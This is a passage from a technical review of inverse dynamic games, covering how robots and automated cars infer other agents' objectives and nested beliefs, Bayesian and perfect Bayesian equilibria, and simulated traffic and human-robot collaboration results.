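The equilibrium constraint is awkward because checking it requires solving an optimisation problem for every player. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) replaces it with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold when no player can gain by making a small change to its own plan. An ordinary optimiser can handle these conditions, but they may also hold at points where a player would gain by making a large change. The measurements appear only in the likelihood,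 so the method of *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023) can reconstruct unmeasured states and actions while it estimates the parameters. Both methods assume open-loop plans, or are usually run with them. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) poses the same problem with a feedback equilibrium as the constraint.

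To improve a guess at $\theta$, the optimiser needs to know how the equilibrium moves when $\theta$ changes. Write the conditions that hold with equality as $F(v,\theta) = 0$, where $v$ collects all the players' plans and multipliers. At an equilibrium $v^*$ these conditions must go on holding as $\theta$ changes, so

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial \theta} = 0,$$

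which is a linear system for the unknown $\partial v^*/\partial\theta$.

For example, suppose a person and a robot push a cart together. Alone, the person would push with force $\theta$ and the robot with force 1, but each pushes half a unit less for every unit the other supplies. The equilibrium conditions are $u_H = \theta - u_R/2$ and $u_R = 1 - u_H/2$. If $\theta$ rises, the person pushes harder, the robot eases off, and the person makes up part of the difference, so $u_H$ rises by 4/3 for each unit of $\theta$. If the robot guesses $\theta = 1$, it predicts that the person will push with force 0.67. If the person pushes with 0.8 instead, the robot divides the error of 0.13 by 4/3 and corrects its guess by 0.1 to $\theta = 1.1$, which fits exactly. If it treated its own push as fixed, it would divide by 1 and overestimate $\theta$.

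*Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) built this derivative into a game solver so that a vehicle can revise its estimates of other drivers' objectives as it drives. In two simulated traffic scenarios, the method outperformed both earlier game-theoretic planners and planners that did not use a game.

### One estimate or a whole distribution

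Maximum likelihood returns one value of $\theta$ even when many values fit equally well. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm this can cause at a simulated intersection. The other car either goes straight or turns left across the robot's path, with equal probability, and the robot has to infer the car's goal from the car's last 15 positions and headings.

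The method learns the prior and the posterior from 560 simulated encounters that aren't labeled with anyone's goal. One neural network turns the observations into a distribution over a hidden code, and another turns each code into a possible goal. A game solver computes the trajectories that this goal would produce, and training adjusts the networks until these match the observed ones, using gradients passed through the solver as described above. After training, the robot no longer needs the solver to form a belief, and it can draw 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds.

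Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 trials. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer together than they ever did when the robot knew the goal. The table gives the collision rates for trials in which the other car turned left.

| What the robot plans with | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
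| Maximum likelihood, search started at random | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, search started from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A goal drawn from the prior, with no inference | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Maximum likelihood performed barely better than ignoring the other car's movements. Until that car enters the intersection, going straight and turning left explain its path about equally well, so the likelihood is nearly flat and the optimiser's estimate is close to arbitrary. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the robot inferred that the other car was going straight, drove on, and detected the turn too late to avoid a crash. When it used the posterior instead, the robot accounted for both possibilities and gave way.

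However, planning with the single most probable goal from the posterior already removed most of the collisions, so the table does not support rejecting point estimates altogether. The rates in the first column are consistent with a group of 129 trials, in which 0.78% would be one collision. Planning with the whole posterior has a clearer advantage when the robot arrives first, where relying on one goal sometimes sent both cars into the intersection together. It also caused some unnecessary caution when the other car went straight.

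Evidence about a player's objective can also come from its appearance, not only its actions. In another test, a fifth of the other vehicles were trucks, which could not turn left, and half of the cars did turn left. A robot that sees a truck can rule out a left turn, and one that sees a car can raise the probability of a left turn from 0.4 to 0.5 before the car's movements provide any evidence. The collision rate with left-turning cars was 0.58% when the robot used both camera images and trajectories, and 1.73% when it used trajectories alone.

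In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026) compute a posterior over the unknown cost weights without training a network. Their games run in continuous time, and the conditions for a feedback equilibrium are linear in these weights. Each measurement of the state, its rate of change and the players' actions therefore gives a few linear equations for the weights, with some error. If the prior and the errors are Gaussian, so is the posterior, and a short formula updates it with each new sample.

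In a simulated linear-quadratic game, researchers estimated one player's costs from 30 samples taken 0.01 seconds apart and predicted its behaviour over six seconds. They used 10,000 draws from the posterior to build an envelope around the predicted trajectories. With 99% confidence, a new trajectory drawn from the posterior has at most a 5.31% probability of leaving this envelope. This bound applies to the real player only as far as the model and the prior are right. In a second, nonlinear game, the estimates were close to the truth in states the players had visited but stayed uncertain elsewhere.

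Both studies used simulated players rather than people. These played the kind of game that the method assumes, and the priors matched the distributions that generated their objectives, so the results show how well inference can work when the model is right.

### Objectives that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even unlimited data may not be enough to determine what a player wants. A parameter is *identifiable* if no other value would produce the same behaviour, and rewards often are not identifiable. A driver who values going at 12 and waiting at 10 makes the same Boltzmann choices as one who values them at 2 and 0, because the choice probabilities depend only on the difference. The scale of the values is also ambiguous, since $\beta$ and $Q$ appear only as a product. Values of 20 and 0 with $\beta = 0.1$ give the same choices as 2 and 0 with $\beta = 1$.

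Researchers usually remove these ambiguities by convention. Bianchin and colleagues fix one of the weights on effort. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which estimates rewards and rationality together in competitive games, fixes the overall size of the reward parameters. Even then, the solution is unique only if the players don't choose uniformly at random and their behaviour yields enough independent equations.

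The number of equations depends on what the other player does. Suppose the southern car eases off half the time, and an observer wants to learn how much a western driver values going first and giving way. An ordinary driver has values of 7 and 2. A driver with values of 8 and 3 would behave the same way, because for both drivers driving on is worth half a point less than easing off. The two drivers differ only if the southern car eases off more or less often. If it always eases off, driving on is better than easing off by 1 point for the ordinary driver and by 2 for the other.

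Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that this can matter for decisions as well as for explanation. They construct games in which someone who watches a player respond to one fixed policy cannot reliably find a good policy of their own, however many responses they see. Varying the policy that the player responds to solves this problem. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, give the exact condition for the reward parameters to be unique in zero-sum games with Boltzmann-rational players. If one player has $m$ actions and the other $n$, their behaviour gives $m+n-2$ equations, and there must be as many independent equations as parameters. Otherwise, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour.

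Physical circumstances can hide an objective too. Jain and colleagues simulated a car stuck behind a slower one on a single-lane road. An observer can infer from the rear car's speed that its driver would like to go at least that fast, but not how much faster. Their posterior over the driver's objective stayed broad and close to the prior in these cases, but narrowed when the front car was fast enough not to hold up the rear car.

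In the crossing example of Chen and colleagues, a driver's aggressiveness affects only the penalty for coming too close to the other car. That penalty vanishes once the cars have passed each other, so both types then drive alike and their actions no longer help distinguish them. Plain Bayesian updating would leave the belief unchanged, but mixing in the prior at each step pulls the belief back toward the prior, because no new evidence counteracts it. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the paper's time step of a twentieth of a second, the observer would lose half of what it had learned in about 0.7 seconds.

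## What if each player is also guessing what the other believes?

In the hurried-or-patient example, only the driver had a type. Suppose the automated car also has one, either polite or assertive. With a polite car, a hurried driver still gets 2 for going and 0 for waiting. A hurried driver who thinks the car is assertive expects to brake hard halfway across, and so values going at −1 and waiting at 0. With $\beta = 1$, this driver waits with probability 0.73. A patient driver, who values going at 0 and waiting at 1 with either kind of car, waits with the same probability.

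Suppose the car is polite, but a hurried driver wrongly thinks it is assertive and waits. If the car assumes that the driver knows it is polite, its belief that the driver is hurried falls from 0.5 to 0.14, as before. If the car allows for the mistake, it treats both types of driver as equally likely to have waited, so its belief stays at 0.5. The first inference can also prolong the misunderstanding, because a car that is nearly sure the driver is happy to wait may go first, and the driver will take this as proof that the car is assertive.

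Without knowing whether the driver is mistaken, the car can hold a belief over all four combinations of what the driver wants and what the driver thinks of the car. If the combinations start out equally likely, one "wait" lowers the belief in "hurried" to 0.37 and raises the belief that the driver thinks the car is assertive from 0.5 to 0.63. However, the car learns more slowly from drivers who do understand it. One "go" now raises the belief in "hurried" to 0.68, compared with 0.77 before.

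Psychologists and roboticists call this kind of reasoning a *second-order theory of mind*. According to *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024), most robots that model people use only a first-order one, estimating the person's goal but not what the person expects the robot to do.

### The regress

There is no obvious reason to stop at second-order beliefs either, since the driver may also be guessing what the car guesses. Harsanyi's types were meant to handle this regress. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Siniscalchi, 2007) shows how with a small two-player example, which also works for two drivers who may each be hurried or patient. Each driver also has one of two outlooks, which determines what that driver believes about the other's objective and outlook.

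| Driver and outlook | Belief about the other driver |
|---|---|
| **Southern, outlook 1** | Certainly patient, with outlook 1 |
| **Southern, outlook 2** | Certainly has outlook 2; patient with probability 0.3, hurried with probability 0.7 |
| **Western, outlook 1** | Patient with outlook 2, or hurried with outlook 1, at even odds |
| **Western, outlook 2** | Certainly hurried, with outlook 2 |

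A southern driver with outlook 1 is certain that the western driver is patient. She is also certain that he thinks she is equally likely to be hurried or patient. At the next level, she is certain that he thinks there is a 50% chance that she is 70% sure he is hurried. The table gives every further level in the same way, so its four rows contain an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

The table doesn't require a common prior, and no common prior that gives every outlook some chance could produce it. A western driver with outlook 1 thinks the southern driver might have outlook 2, but a southern driver with outlook 2 is certain that the western driver doesn't have outlook 1. The table only records beliefs, so a robot still has to get these numbers from somewhere and update them as it drives.

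Updating is much easier when the players have a common prior, independent types and public actions. *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015) shows that each player's belief then comes from one common belief, which depends only on the actions everyone has seen. The southern driver has seen the same actions as the western driver, so she can work out exactly what he believes about her, and neither driver has to guess at beliefs at the second level or above.

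The common belief can still be wrong. If the prior is that 80% of automated cars are assertive, the driver will think a polite car is probably assertive, but the car will know exactly what the driver mistakenly believes.

Independence matters here. On an icy road, each driver may privately feel how slippery the surface is, so one driver's evidence says something about the other's. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, study this case, with an unknown state of the world $v$ and private noisy observations of it. They point out that the chain of beliefs continues for as long as each new level is private, and stops once a level is public or follows from the previous one by a publicly known rule. In their model it stops at the second level. Given $v$, the players' observations are independent, so the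 public record of actions determines how likely each possible belief $\xi_2$ of the second player would be for each value of $v$. Call this $\pi(\xi_2 \mid v)$. The first player only has to average it using her own belief $\xi_1$:

$$P_1(\xi_2) = \sum_v \xi_1(v)\, \pi(\xi_2 \mid v).$$

A driver who finds the road slippery expects the other driver to find it slippery too, and the formula determines how slippery. If everything is linear and Gaussian, her estimate of the other driver's estimate is a linear function of her own.

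### Stopping at a fixed depth

A robot can also stop reasoning about nested beliefs after a few levels. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) does this by extending the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which a single planner cannot see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. The interactive version adds a model of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs, to the state. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and each further level adds beliefs about agents at the level below. To update its belief, an agent has to work out what the other agent probably saw and how that would have changed the other agent's beliefs.

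If an agent considers at most $M$ models at each level, planning at level $l$ requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. An agent that reasons to a fixed depth may also fail to predict one that reasons more deeply. Greater depth can't fully solve this problem, because a perfect reasoner would need a model of the other agent's model of itself.

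Planning takes much less computation when both players see the full state. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), a level-0 planner assumes that the other agent acts at random, a planner at a higher level assumes that the other reasons at some lower level, and computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels. But the chosen action can depend heavily on the planner's level. With the original payoffs at the crossing, a level-0 driver expects the other to drive on half the time, so easing off is worth 4 and driving on 3.5, and she eases off. A level-1 driver expects to meet a level-0 driver and drives on, while a level-2 driver who expects to meet a level-1 driver eases off. If both drivers are at level 1, they both drive on and collide.

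In a task with less conflict, two levels can be enough to help. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differed in colour, fill, number and shape, and the rule used one of these features. After each card, the learner made a statement about what it had understood. It is hard for a teacher to know which rules the learner still considers possible. Someone teaching that red goes left and blue goes right may keep placing red and blue cards without noticing that those cards haven't ruled out a rule based on shape.

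The second-order learner kept several models of the teacher, each with a different degree of bias, and gave more weight to those that predicted the teacher's cards. If the teacher seemed to overestimate what the learner knew, the learner might reply with two statements, for example that the teacher apparently wanted it to learn that the rule was about shape, but that fill was still possible. A simpler learner tracked only the rule. To keep the comparison fair, it also made two statements whenever the second-order learner would have, and a third version made two statements at random moments.

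Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 participants, each of whom taught all three learners in person. Participants chose more informative cards, relative to the best card available, when teaching the second-order learner, and they rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for both alternatives). The effect on efficiency was less clear. Participants needed fewer cards than with the simpler learner in a direct comparison (p < 0.044), but the difference across all three learners fell just short of significance, and total teaching time didn't differ significantly. Many participants couldn't tell the learners apart. The study supports using second-order reasoning to decide what feedback to give. It is weaker evidence for driving, because the teacher and learner had the same goal and the learner could explain itself in words.

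### Allowing the other driver to be wrong

Chen and colleagues isolate the error from the opening example by comparing two ways of reading the same belief. Both cars in their crossing update the common prior from the same actions, so they always share a belief $p(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ over pairs of types. Car 1 knows its own true type $\theta_1^*$. A *non-empathetic* car uses that knowledge when it estimates the other:

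$$\tilde\theta_2 = \arg\max_{\theta_2}\, p(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1^*).$$

An *empathetic* car finds the most probable pair, as an observer without inside knowledge would, and keeps only the second half of it:

$$(\hat\theta_1,\hat\theta_2) = \arg\max_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\, p(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

"Empathetic" here means that the estimate allows for the possibility that the other driver is wrong about car 1, not that car 1 cares about the other driver's reward. In both versions, car 1 still plans with its own true type.

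The two can give opposite answers, for example when car 1 is not aggressive and the shared belief after a few actions is as follows.

| | Car 2 aggressive | Car 2 not aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 aggressive** | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Car 1 not aggressive** | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The non-empathetic car knows the bottom row is correct about car 1, so it looks only at that row and concludes that car 2 is aggressive. The empathetic car picks the largest entry, 0.40, and concludes that car 2 is not aggressive. If car 2's driver has been reacting to a car she thought was aggressive, the top row is a better guide to her behaviour, even though it is wrong about car 1.

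Chen and colleagues simulated pairs of cars whose drivers were either both aggressive or both non-aggressive. In each pair, either both cars used the empathetic estimate or neither did. The prior gave each driver a 0.8 probability of being aggressive in some simulations, and of being non-aggressive in others. When the prior was wrong about both drivers, empathetic pairs had higher total rewards and fewer collisions than non-empathetic pairs. The non-empathetic cars never settled on the right policy for the pair of types. The empathetic cars tended to find it when they were behind, perhaps because the leading car's acceleration reveals more about its driver.

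Empathy made little difference when the prior was right because, if the most probable pair already contains car 1's true type, fixing that type leaves the estimate unchanged. Empathy can therefore only matter when the shared belief is wrong about the type of the car doing the estimating.

Even then, the empathetic estimate may not help. A driver who recognises the make of car and knows that it always yields is not using the shared prior, so the estimate leaves out a fact she is acting on. In the opening example, a belief of 0.14 would be right for a driver who actually knew that the car was polite. The simulations don't test this case, or pairs in which only one driver is aggressive or only one car is empathetic. Chen and colleagues also hypothesised only that there would be an improvement from some set of starting positions. The results show that ignoring the other driver's mistake can cause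 collisions, but not how often it would do so in traffic.

### When both players are learning

The other driver's belief also changes during the encounter. Soltanian and Zhang therefore have each player track what the other has learned so far. They start from the usual method, in which the robot predicts the person's action from its current estimate $\hat\theta_H$, compares this with the actual action $u_H$, and moves the estimate to reduce the error:

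$$\hat\theta_H \leftarrow \hat\theta_H - \alpha\,\big(\pi_H(x;\hat\theta_H,\theta_R) - u_H\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta_H}\, \pi_H(x;\hat\theta_H,\theta_R).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\pi_H$ is the person's policy in the game with these parameters. The robot mistakenly puts its own true $\theta_R$ into that policy, as though the person knew it.

In the cart example from the section on inference, let $\theta_H$ and $\theta_R$ be the forces with which the person and the robot would push alone, both now equal to 1. If the person knows both parameters, the equilibrium push is $u_H = \tfrac{4}{3}\theta_H - \tfrac{2}{3}\theta_R$, or 0.67. A person who thinks that $\theta_R$ is 0.7 pushes with 0.87 instead, to make up for a robot that seems less willing to push. A robot that assumes the person knows $\theta_R$ attributes the extra force to a higher $\theta_H$, which it infers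 to be 1.15. The person's underestimate of $\theta_R$ by 0.3 therefore leads the robot to overestimate $\theta_H$ by half as much.

Soltanian and Zhang replace $\theta_R$ with $\hat\theta_R$, the robot's running estimate of what the person currently believes about it. The robot then has two estimates to update at each step, and each depends on the other:

$$\hat\theta_{H,t+1} = h_R\big(\hat\theta_{H,t},\,\hat\theta_{R,t},\,u_{H,t},\,x_t\big), \qquad \hat\theta_{R,t+1} = h_H\big(\hat\theta_{R,t},\,\hat\theta_{H,t},\,u_{R,t},\,x_t\big).$$

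The function $h_R$ is the robot's learning rule, and $h_H$ is the person's. The robot already knows $\theta_R$, so it uses the second equation to simulate how the person learns from the robot's actions as the person sees them. In the cart example, a robot that knows the person's estimate is 0.7 recovers $\theta_H = 1$ from a single push.

If both players run these equations from the same starting estimates, they compute the same two numbers throughout, so each knows what the other currently believes. This stops the regress, just as it does with a common prior.

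In one simulation, a simulated person steers a lunar lander while a machine controls the thrust. Only the person knows the landing site's horizontal position, and only the machine knows its vertical position. When each assumed the other was fully informed, their estimates overshot and the craft came down in the wrong place. With the coupled updates, both estimates converged to the true values and the craft landed close to the target.

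Soltanian and Zhang also simulated 300 crossings of two cars, with the aggressiveness of each drawn at random. Each encounter lasted five seconds.

| What each car does | Collisions in 300 crossings |
|---|---|
| Knows the other's objective | 0 |
| Learns, assuming that the other is fully informed | 12 |
| Learns, and tracks the other's learning | 4 |
| Also signals its objective, with weight 0.1 | 1 |
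| Also signals its objective, with weight 1 | 0 |
| Also signals its objective, with weight 10 | 0 |

The signalling versions add $\eta\,\lVert \hat\theta_{k,t+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2$ to the cost of each car $k$, which penalises the gap between the car's true parameter and what the other car will believe about it one step later, with weight $\eta$. A car with this term will do somewhat worse on its original objective to make that objective easier to infer. The counts are too small to rank the three weights, and the difference between four collisions and none could be partly due to chance. The drop from 12 to 4 is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it on its own. The learning errors also support it, since tracking was more accurate than the fully informed assumption and signalling was more accurate still.

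The four remaining collisions show that removing the bias isn't enough if learning takes too long. Slow learning may also explain part of the harm from the usual assumption. With the cart, if both players make that assumption and correct their estimates fully after every push, their errors change sign and halve each time, so both estimates converge to the true values. Two cars one second from a crossing may not have time for those corrections.

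The method assumes that each player knows the other's learning rule and starting estimates. Two cars from the same manufacturer could satisfy this by design, but it is hard to see how a robot and a stranger could. With a wrong starting estimate, tracking the other player's beliefs can be worse than not tracking them. If the person with the cart thinks that $\theta_R$ is 0.9 and the robot is sure that the person thinks 0.7, the robot infers $\theta_H = 0.9$. If the robot had assumed that the person knew the true $\theta_R$, it would have inferred 1.05, which is closer to the true $\theta_H$. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that a person's learning rule may be unknown and leave learning it to future work.

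### Finding a misunderstanding from outside

An observer, who might be a city regulator studying recorded traffic, can try to infer the players' beliefs along with their objectives. Ordinary inverse games don't infer these beliefs, because they look for a single game that all the players know and are playing. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) lets each player believe a different game is being played.

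For two cars, write $\theta_{ij}$ for what car $i$ takes car $j$'s parameter to be. Car 1 knows its own parameter $\theta_{11}$ and has an estimate $\theta_{12}$ of the other's, which together make up $\Theta_1 = (\theta_{11},\theta_{12})$. Car 2 has $\Theta_2 = (\theta_{21},\theta_{22})$. Each car computes a Nash equilibrium of the game it has in mind, with a plan for both cars, and carries out its own part. What happens on the road combines car 1's half of one equilibrium with car 2's half of another, and may be an equilibrium of neither game. The observer solves

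$$\max_{\Theta_1,\Theta_2}\; p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x},\mathbf{u}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{u} = \big(\mathbf{u}_1^{(1)},\, \mathbf{u}_2^{(2)}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ stands for the measurements, $\mathbf{x}$ for the cars' trajectories, and $\mathbf{u}_i^{(i)}$ for car $i$'s own part of an equilibrium of the game with parameters $\Theta_i$. The ordinary problem is the special case $\Theta_1 = \Theta_2$. Khan and colleagues solve the general one by gradient descent, differentiating through each car's equilibrium separately.

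They prove that the ordinary method must leave some error when the two games differ enough. For linear-quadratic games, they derive a lower bound on its loss that depends on how far each player's game is from a kind of average of the two. In their tests on these games, the ordinary method fitted the data worse as the players' estimates grew further apart, while the level-2 method performed much better.

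The more flexible problem is *non-convex*, even for linear-quadratic games. In a convex problem, a guess halfway between two others never has a higher loss than the average of their losses, and a downhill search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Khan and colleagues give a counterexample with two guesses whose losses are 0.061 and 0.603. Their average is 0.332, but the guess halfway between them has a loss of 0.404. These guesses differ only in one player's own costs, so the non-convexity doesn't come only from adding beliefs about the other player. Because of it, a search may end at a false explanation that fits fairly well.

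Khan and colleagues simulated two cars driving side by side on a two-lane road, where both want to be in the lane that car 1 already occupies. They ran 64 simulations, varying the cars' estimates of each other's target. When both estimates were right, car 2 changed lanes safely. Moderate errors sometimes led to aggressive manoeuvres, and larger ones often led to deadlock, with the cars staying side by side. Deadlock can happen if car 1 expects car 2 to stay in its lane, and so has no reason to open a gap, while car 2 expects car 1 to move out of the way.

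An observer who assumes that both drivers know each other's objectives may conclude from the deadlock that both want to stay in their lanes. The level-2 method was also wrong at first. It estimated that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle of the road, which would explain the deadlock and was also where the search had started. Once car 2 began to change lanes, the estimate of its belief about car 1 quickly reached the correct value. The estimate of car 1's belief about car 2 moved correctly towards the other lane but never reached it. By then the cars had separated, and car 1's belief about car 2 no longer affected how it drove.

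In the cart example, a push of 0.87 fits both a person with $\theta_H = 1$ who thinks the robot's parameter is 0.7 and a person with $\theta_H = 1.15$ who knows it is 1. Observing the same push repeatedly can't distinguish the two. Watching the person push alone would reveal $\theta_H$, and the belief could then be inferred from the shared push. In traffic, an observer likewise needs to see a driver without another car in the way, to learn what the driver wants when beliefs about others don't matter, and with one in the way, to get evidence about those beliefs.

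Khan and colleagues hold each driver's beliefs fixed within a 1.5-second window and re-estimate them as the window moves. Unlike Soltanian and Zhang's drivers, theirs don't learn from each other. All three driving methods have so far been tested only with simulated drivers, who solve the games that the methods assume. A real driver may hesitate at a crossing because they misjudged the other car or because they are looking at a road sign, and none of these models has a parameter for such distraction.

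## What is an equilibrium when a player's objective is unknown?

When the southern driver at the crossing can't tell whether the western driver is ordinary or cautious, her choice depends on what each kind of driver would do. An equilibrium therefore has to give an action for both kinds, even though only one of them is actually there.

In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of each player does its best given its belief about the other's type. Let $\sigma_i(\theta_i)$ be the action that player $i$'s strategy gives to type $\theta_i$, and $R_i$ that player's total reward. Then for both players and every type that can occur,

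$$\sigma_i(\theta_i) \in \arg\max_{u_i} \sum_{\theta_j} b_i(\theta_j)\, R_i\big(u_i, \sigma_j(\theta_j); \theta_i\big).$$

If the players know each other's types, the sum has a single term and the condition becomes the ordinary Nash condition.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

This definition tests each strategy only once, before play begins. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) point out in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* that this is too weak for a game with several steps, because it allows equilibria that depend on threats a player would never carry out. Suppose the southern driver chooses first and the western driver sees her choice. His strategy is to drive on whatever she does. She then gets 2 by easing off and 0 by driving on, so she eases off and he gets 7. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if she drove on anyway, he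 would get 0 by driving on and 2 by easing off, so he would not carry out his threat.

To exclude such cases, game theorists require *sequential rationality*, which means that after every history of play, including histories the strategies never produce, each player's remaining plan must be the best from that point on. With private objectives, the best plan depends on the player's beliefs at that point, so the solution has to include beliefs as well as strategies. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a pair of strategies together with beliefs for every history. The strategies must be sequentially rational given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

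If only the robot's type is private, the person's belief changes according to

$$b_{t+1}(\theta_R) \propto b_t(\theta_R)\,\sigma_R(u_R \mid x, b_t, \theta_R),$$

where $\sigma_R(u_R \mid x, b_t, \theta_R)$ is the probability that a robot of type $\theta_R$ takes the action $u_R$.

### Strategies and beliefs in a circle

This is the same update as in the section on inference, except that in an equilibrium the likelihood is the robot's own strategy instead of a fixed model of the other player, such as the Boltzmann formula. The robot chooses that strategy knowing how the person will interpret it.

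In the plate game, suppose the person takes a single plate as a sign that the robot dislikes carrying, and helps. Then some robots that don't much mind carrying also have a reason to bring a single plate. A single plate becomes weaker evidence that the robot dislikes carrying, and the person may have less reason to help. The beliefs and strategies therefore have to be worked out together.

*A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* describes finding an equilibrium as a fixed-point problem over all strategies and beliefs for the whole horizon. No general algorithm breaks this problem into separate steps. The problem also grows quickly because strategies and beliefs depend on the history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

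The circle does not arise if a player's private information matters only in the step when the player uses it. If a robot's dislike of carrying were redrawn at every step, the person would learn nothing useful from how many plates it had just brought. Ouyang and colleagues show that private information can matter to the other player without entering that player's reward. In the plate game, the person's reward never depends directly on $\theta_R$, but the person still has reason to infer $\theta_R$ because it affects what the robot will do next.

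### What an action reveals

Game theorists classify equilibria by how much a player's actions reveal about their private type. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) gives the usual definitions for a game in which a player with a private type sends a signal and another player, the receiver, responds. In a *separating* equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the signal identifies the type. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver's belief stays at the prior. Equilibria in between are *semi-separating*, or partly revealing.

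At the crossing, the two types of western driver separate when the cars choose simultaneously and the southern car eases off, because an ordinary western driver then drives on and a cautious one eases off. They pool when the western driver chooses first, because both types then drive on. The plate game is partly revealing if robots consider only their own costs, because a single plate then shows only that $\theta_R$ lies between 1/3 and 1.

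Types separate only if those with something to gain from imitating another type would lose more by doing so. The standard example is Spence's model of job-market signalling, in which workers use education to show employers how able they are. This works only if studying is enough harder for less able workers that they would rather not imitate the more able ones. Garrido-Merchán contrasts this with messages that don't reduce the sender's payoff, for which there is always an equilibrium where everyone ignores them.

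Pooling can also occur between partners who want the same thing. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023), a person and a robot build a block tower, and the person doesn't know whether the robot can reach every block or only the small ones nearby. Under some conditions, the best plan for the team is for both types of robot to build the smaller tower, so the person never learns which type the robot is. The paper calls a robot *fully opaque* if its actions don't reveal its type whatever the person does, and *rationally opaque* if they don't reveal it as long as the person acts optimally. A pointless move by the person might force a rationally opaque robot to react in a way that shows its type.

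### Beliefs after an unexpected action

Suppose a person expects a robot to bring either two plates or none, depending on its type, but it brings one. Every type had probability zero of doing this, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The basic definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium then lets the person hold any belief about the robot's type.

That freedom can affect ordinary play, because whether an equilibrium exists can depend on what the person would believe after an event that never happens in it. If the person would respond to a single plate by taking over the work, some robots will want to bring one, and the person can no longer expect only two or none. If the person would instead conclude that the robot is quite willing to carry and leave it to finish, no robot gains by bringing one plate.

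Theorists have proposed several restrictions on such beliefs, which Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) review in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*:

- Kreps and Wilson's *sequential equilibrium* imagines that every player occasionally takes every action by mistake, so that Bayes' rule always applies, and then lets the mistakes become rarer and rarer. The beliefs have to be the limit of this process. The condition is strict but hard to check.
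- Fudenberg and Tirole's version covers games with independent types and visible actions. After a surprise, Bayesian updating resumes from whatever belief the player has adopted. If a second person in the kitchen does something odd, this must not change what the first one believes about the robot.
- Bonanno's version, which Konicki and colleagues adopt because an algorithm can check it more easily, ranks all histories by plausibility. A player gives positive probability only to the most plausible histories that fit what they have seen.

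For games with physical dynamics, Ouyang and colleagues also require that players' beliefs give no probability to anything the dynamics rule out. A person who has just watched a robot carry two plates can't believe that its gripper holds only one, even if the action surprised them.

Under another restriction, the *intuitive criterion*, the receiver considers which types could have gained from the unexpected action, compared with what they would have received otherwise. If some types could have gained, the receiver should give no weight to the types that could not.

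### Four models of a person with plates

Losey and Sadigh use the plate game to compare four assumptions that a robot could make about a person who doesn't know $\theta_R$. As before, the game lasts two steps, $\theta_R$ is 0.2 and $\theta_H$ is 0.25, and the penalty for bringing $u$ plates in a step is $\theta u^2$.

A robot with a *fully informed* model behaves as though the person knew $\theta_R$. It therefore has no reason to influence what the person believes, and plays an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A robot with a *teachable* model assumes that it can make the person believe $\theta_R$ has any value it chooses, without any loss to itself. It chooses a value above 1, and a robot with such a value would never carry anything.

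The other two models include a belief $b$ that changes as the person watches. A *rational* person knows that the robot is taking this belief into account, while a *trusting* person assumes that it isn't. Let $\sigma_R^{B}(\theta)$ be what a robot of type $\theta$ does when it considers the person's belief, and $\sigma_R^{N}(\theta)$ what it would do if its type were common knowledge. The two people then solve

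$$u_H^{\text{rational}} = \arg\max_{u_H} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[R_H(\sigma_R^{B}(\theta), u_H)\big], \qquad u_H^{\text{trusting}} = \arg\max_{u_H} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[R_H(\sigma_R^{N}(\theta), u_H)\big].$$

They differ only in the strategy they attribute to the robot. The table gives the results for two priors, one uniform between 0 and 1.5 and one concentrated on low values.

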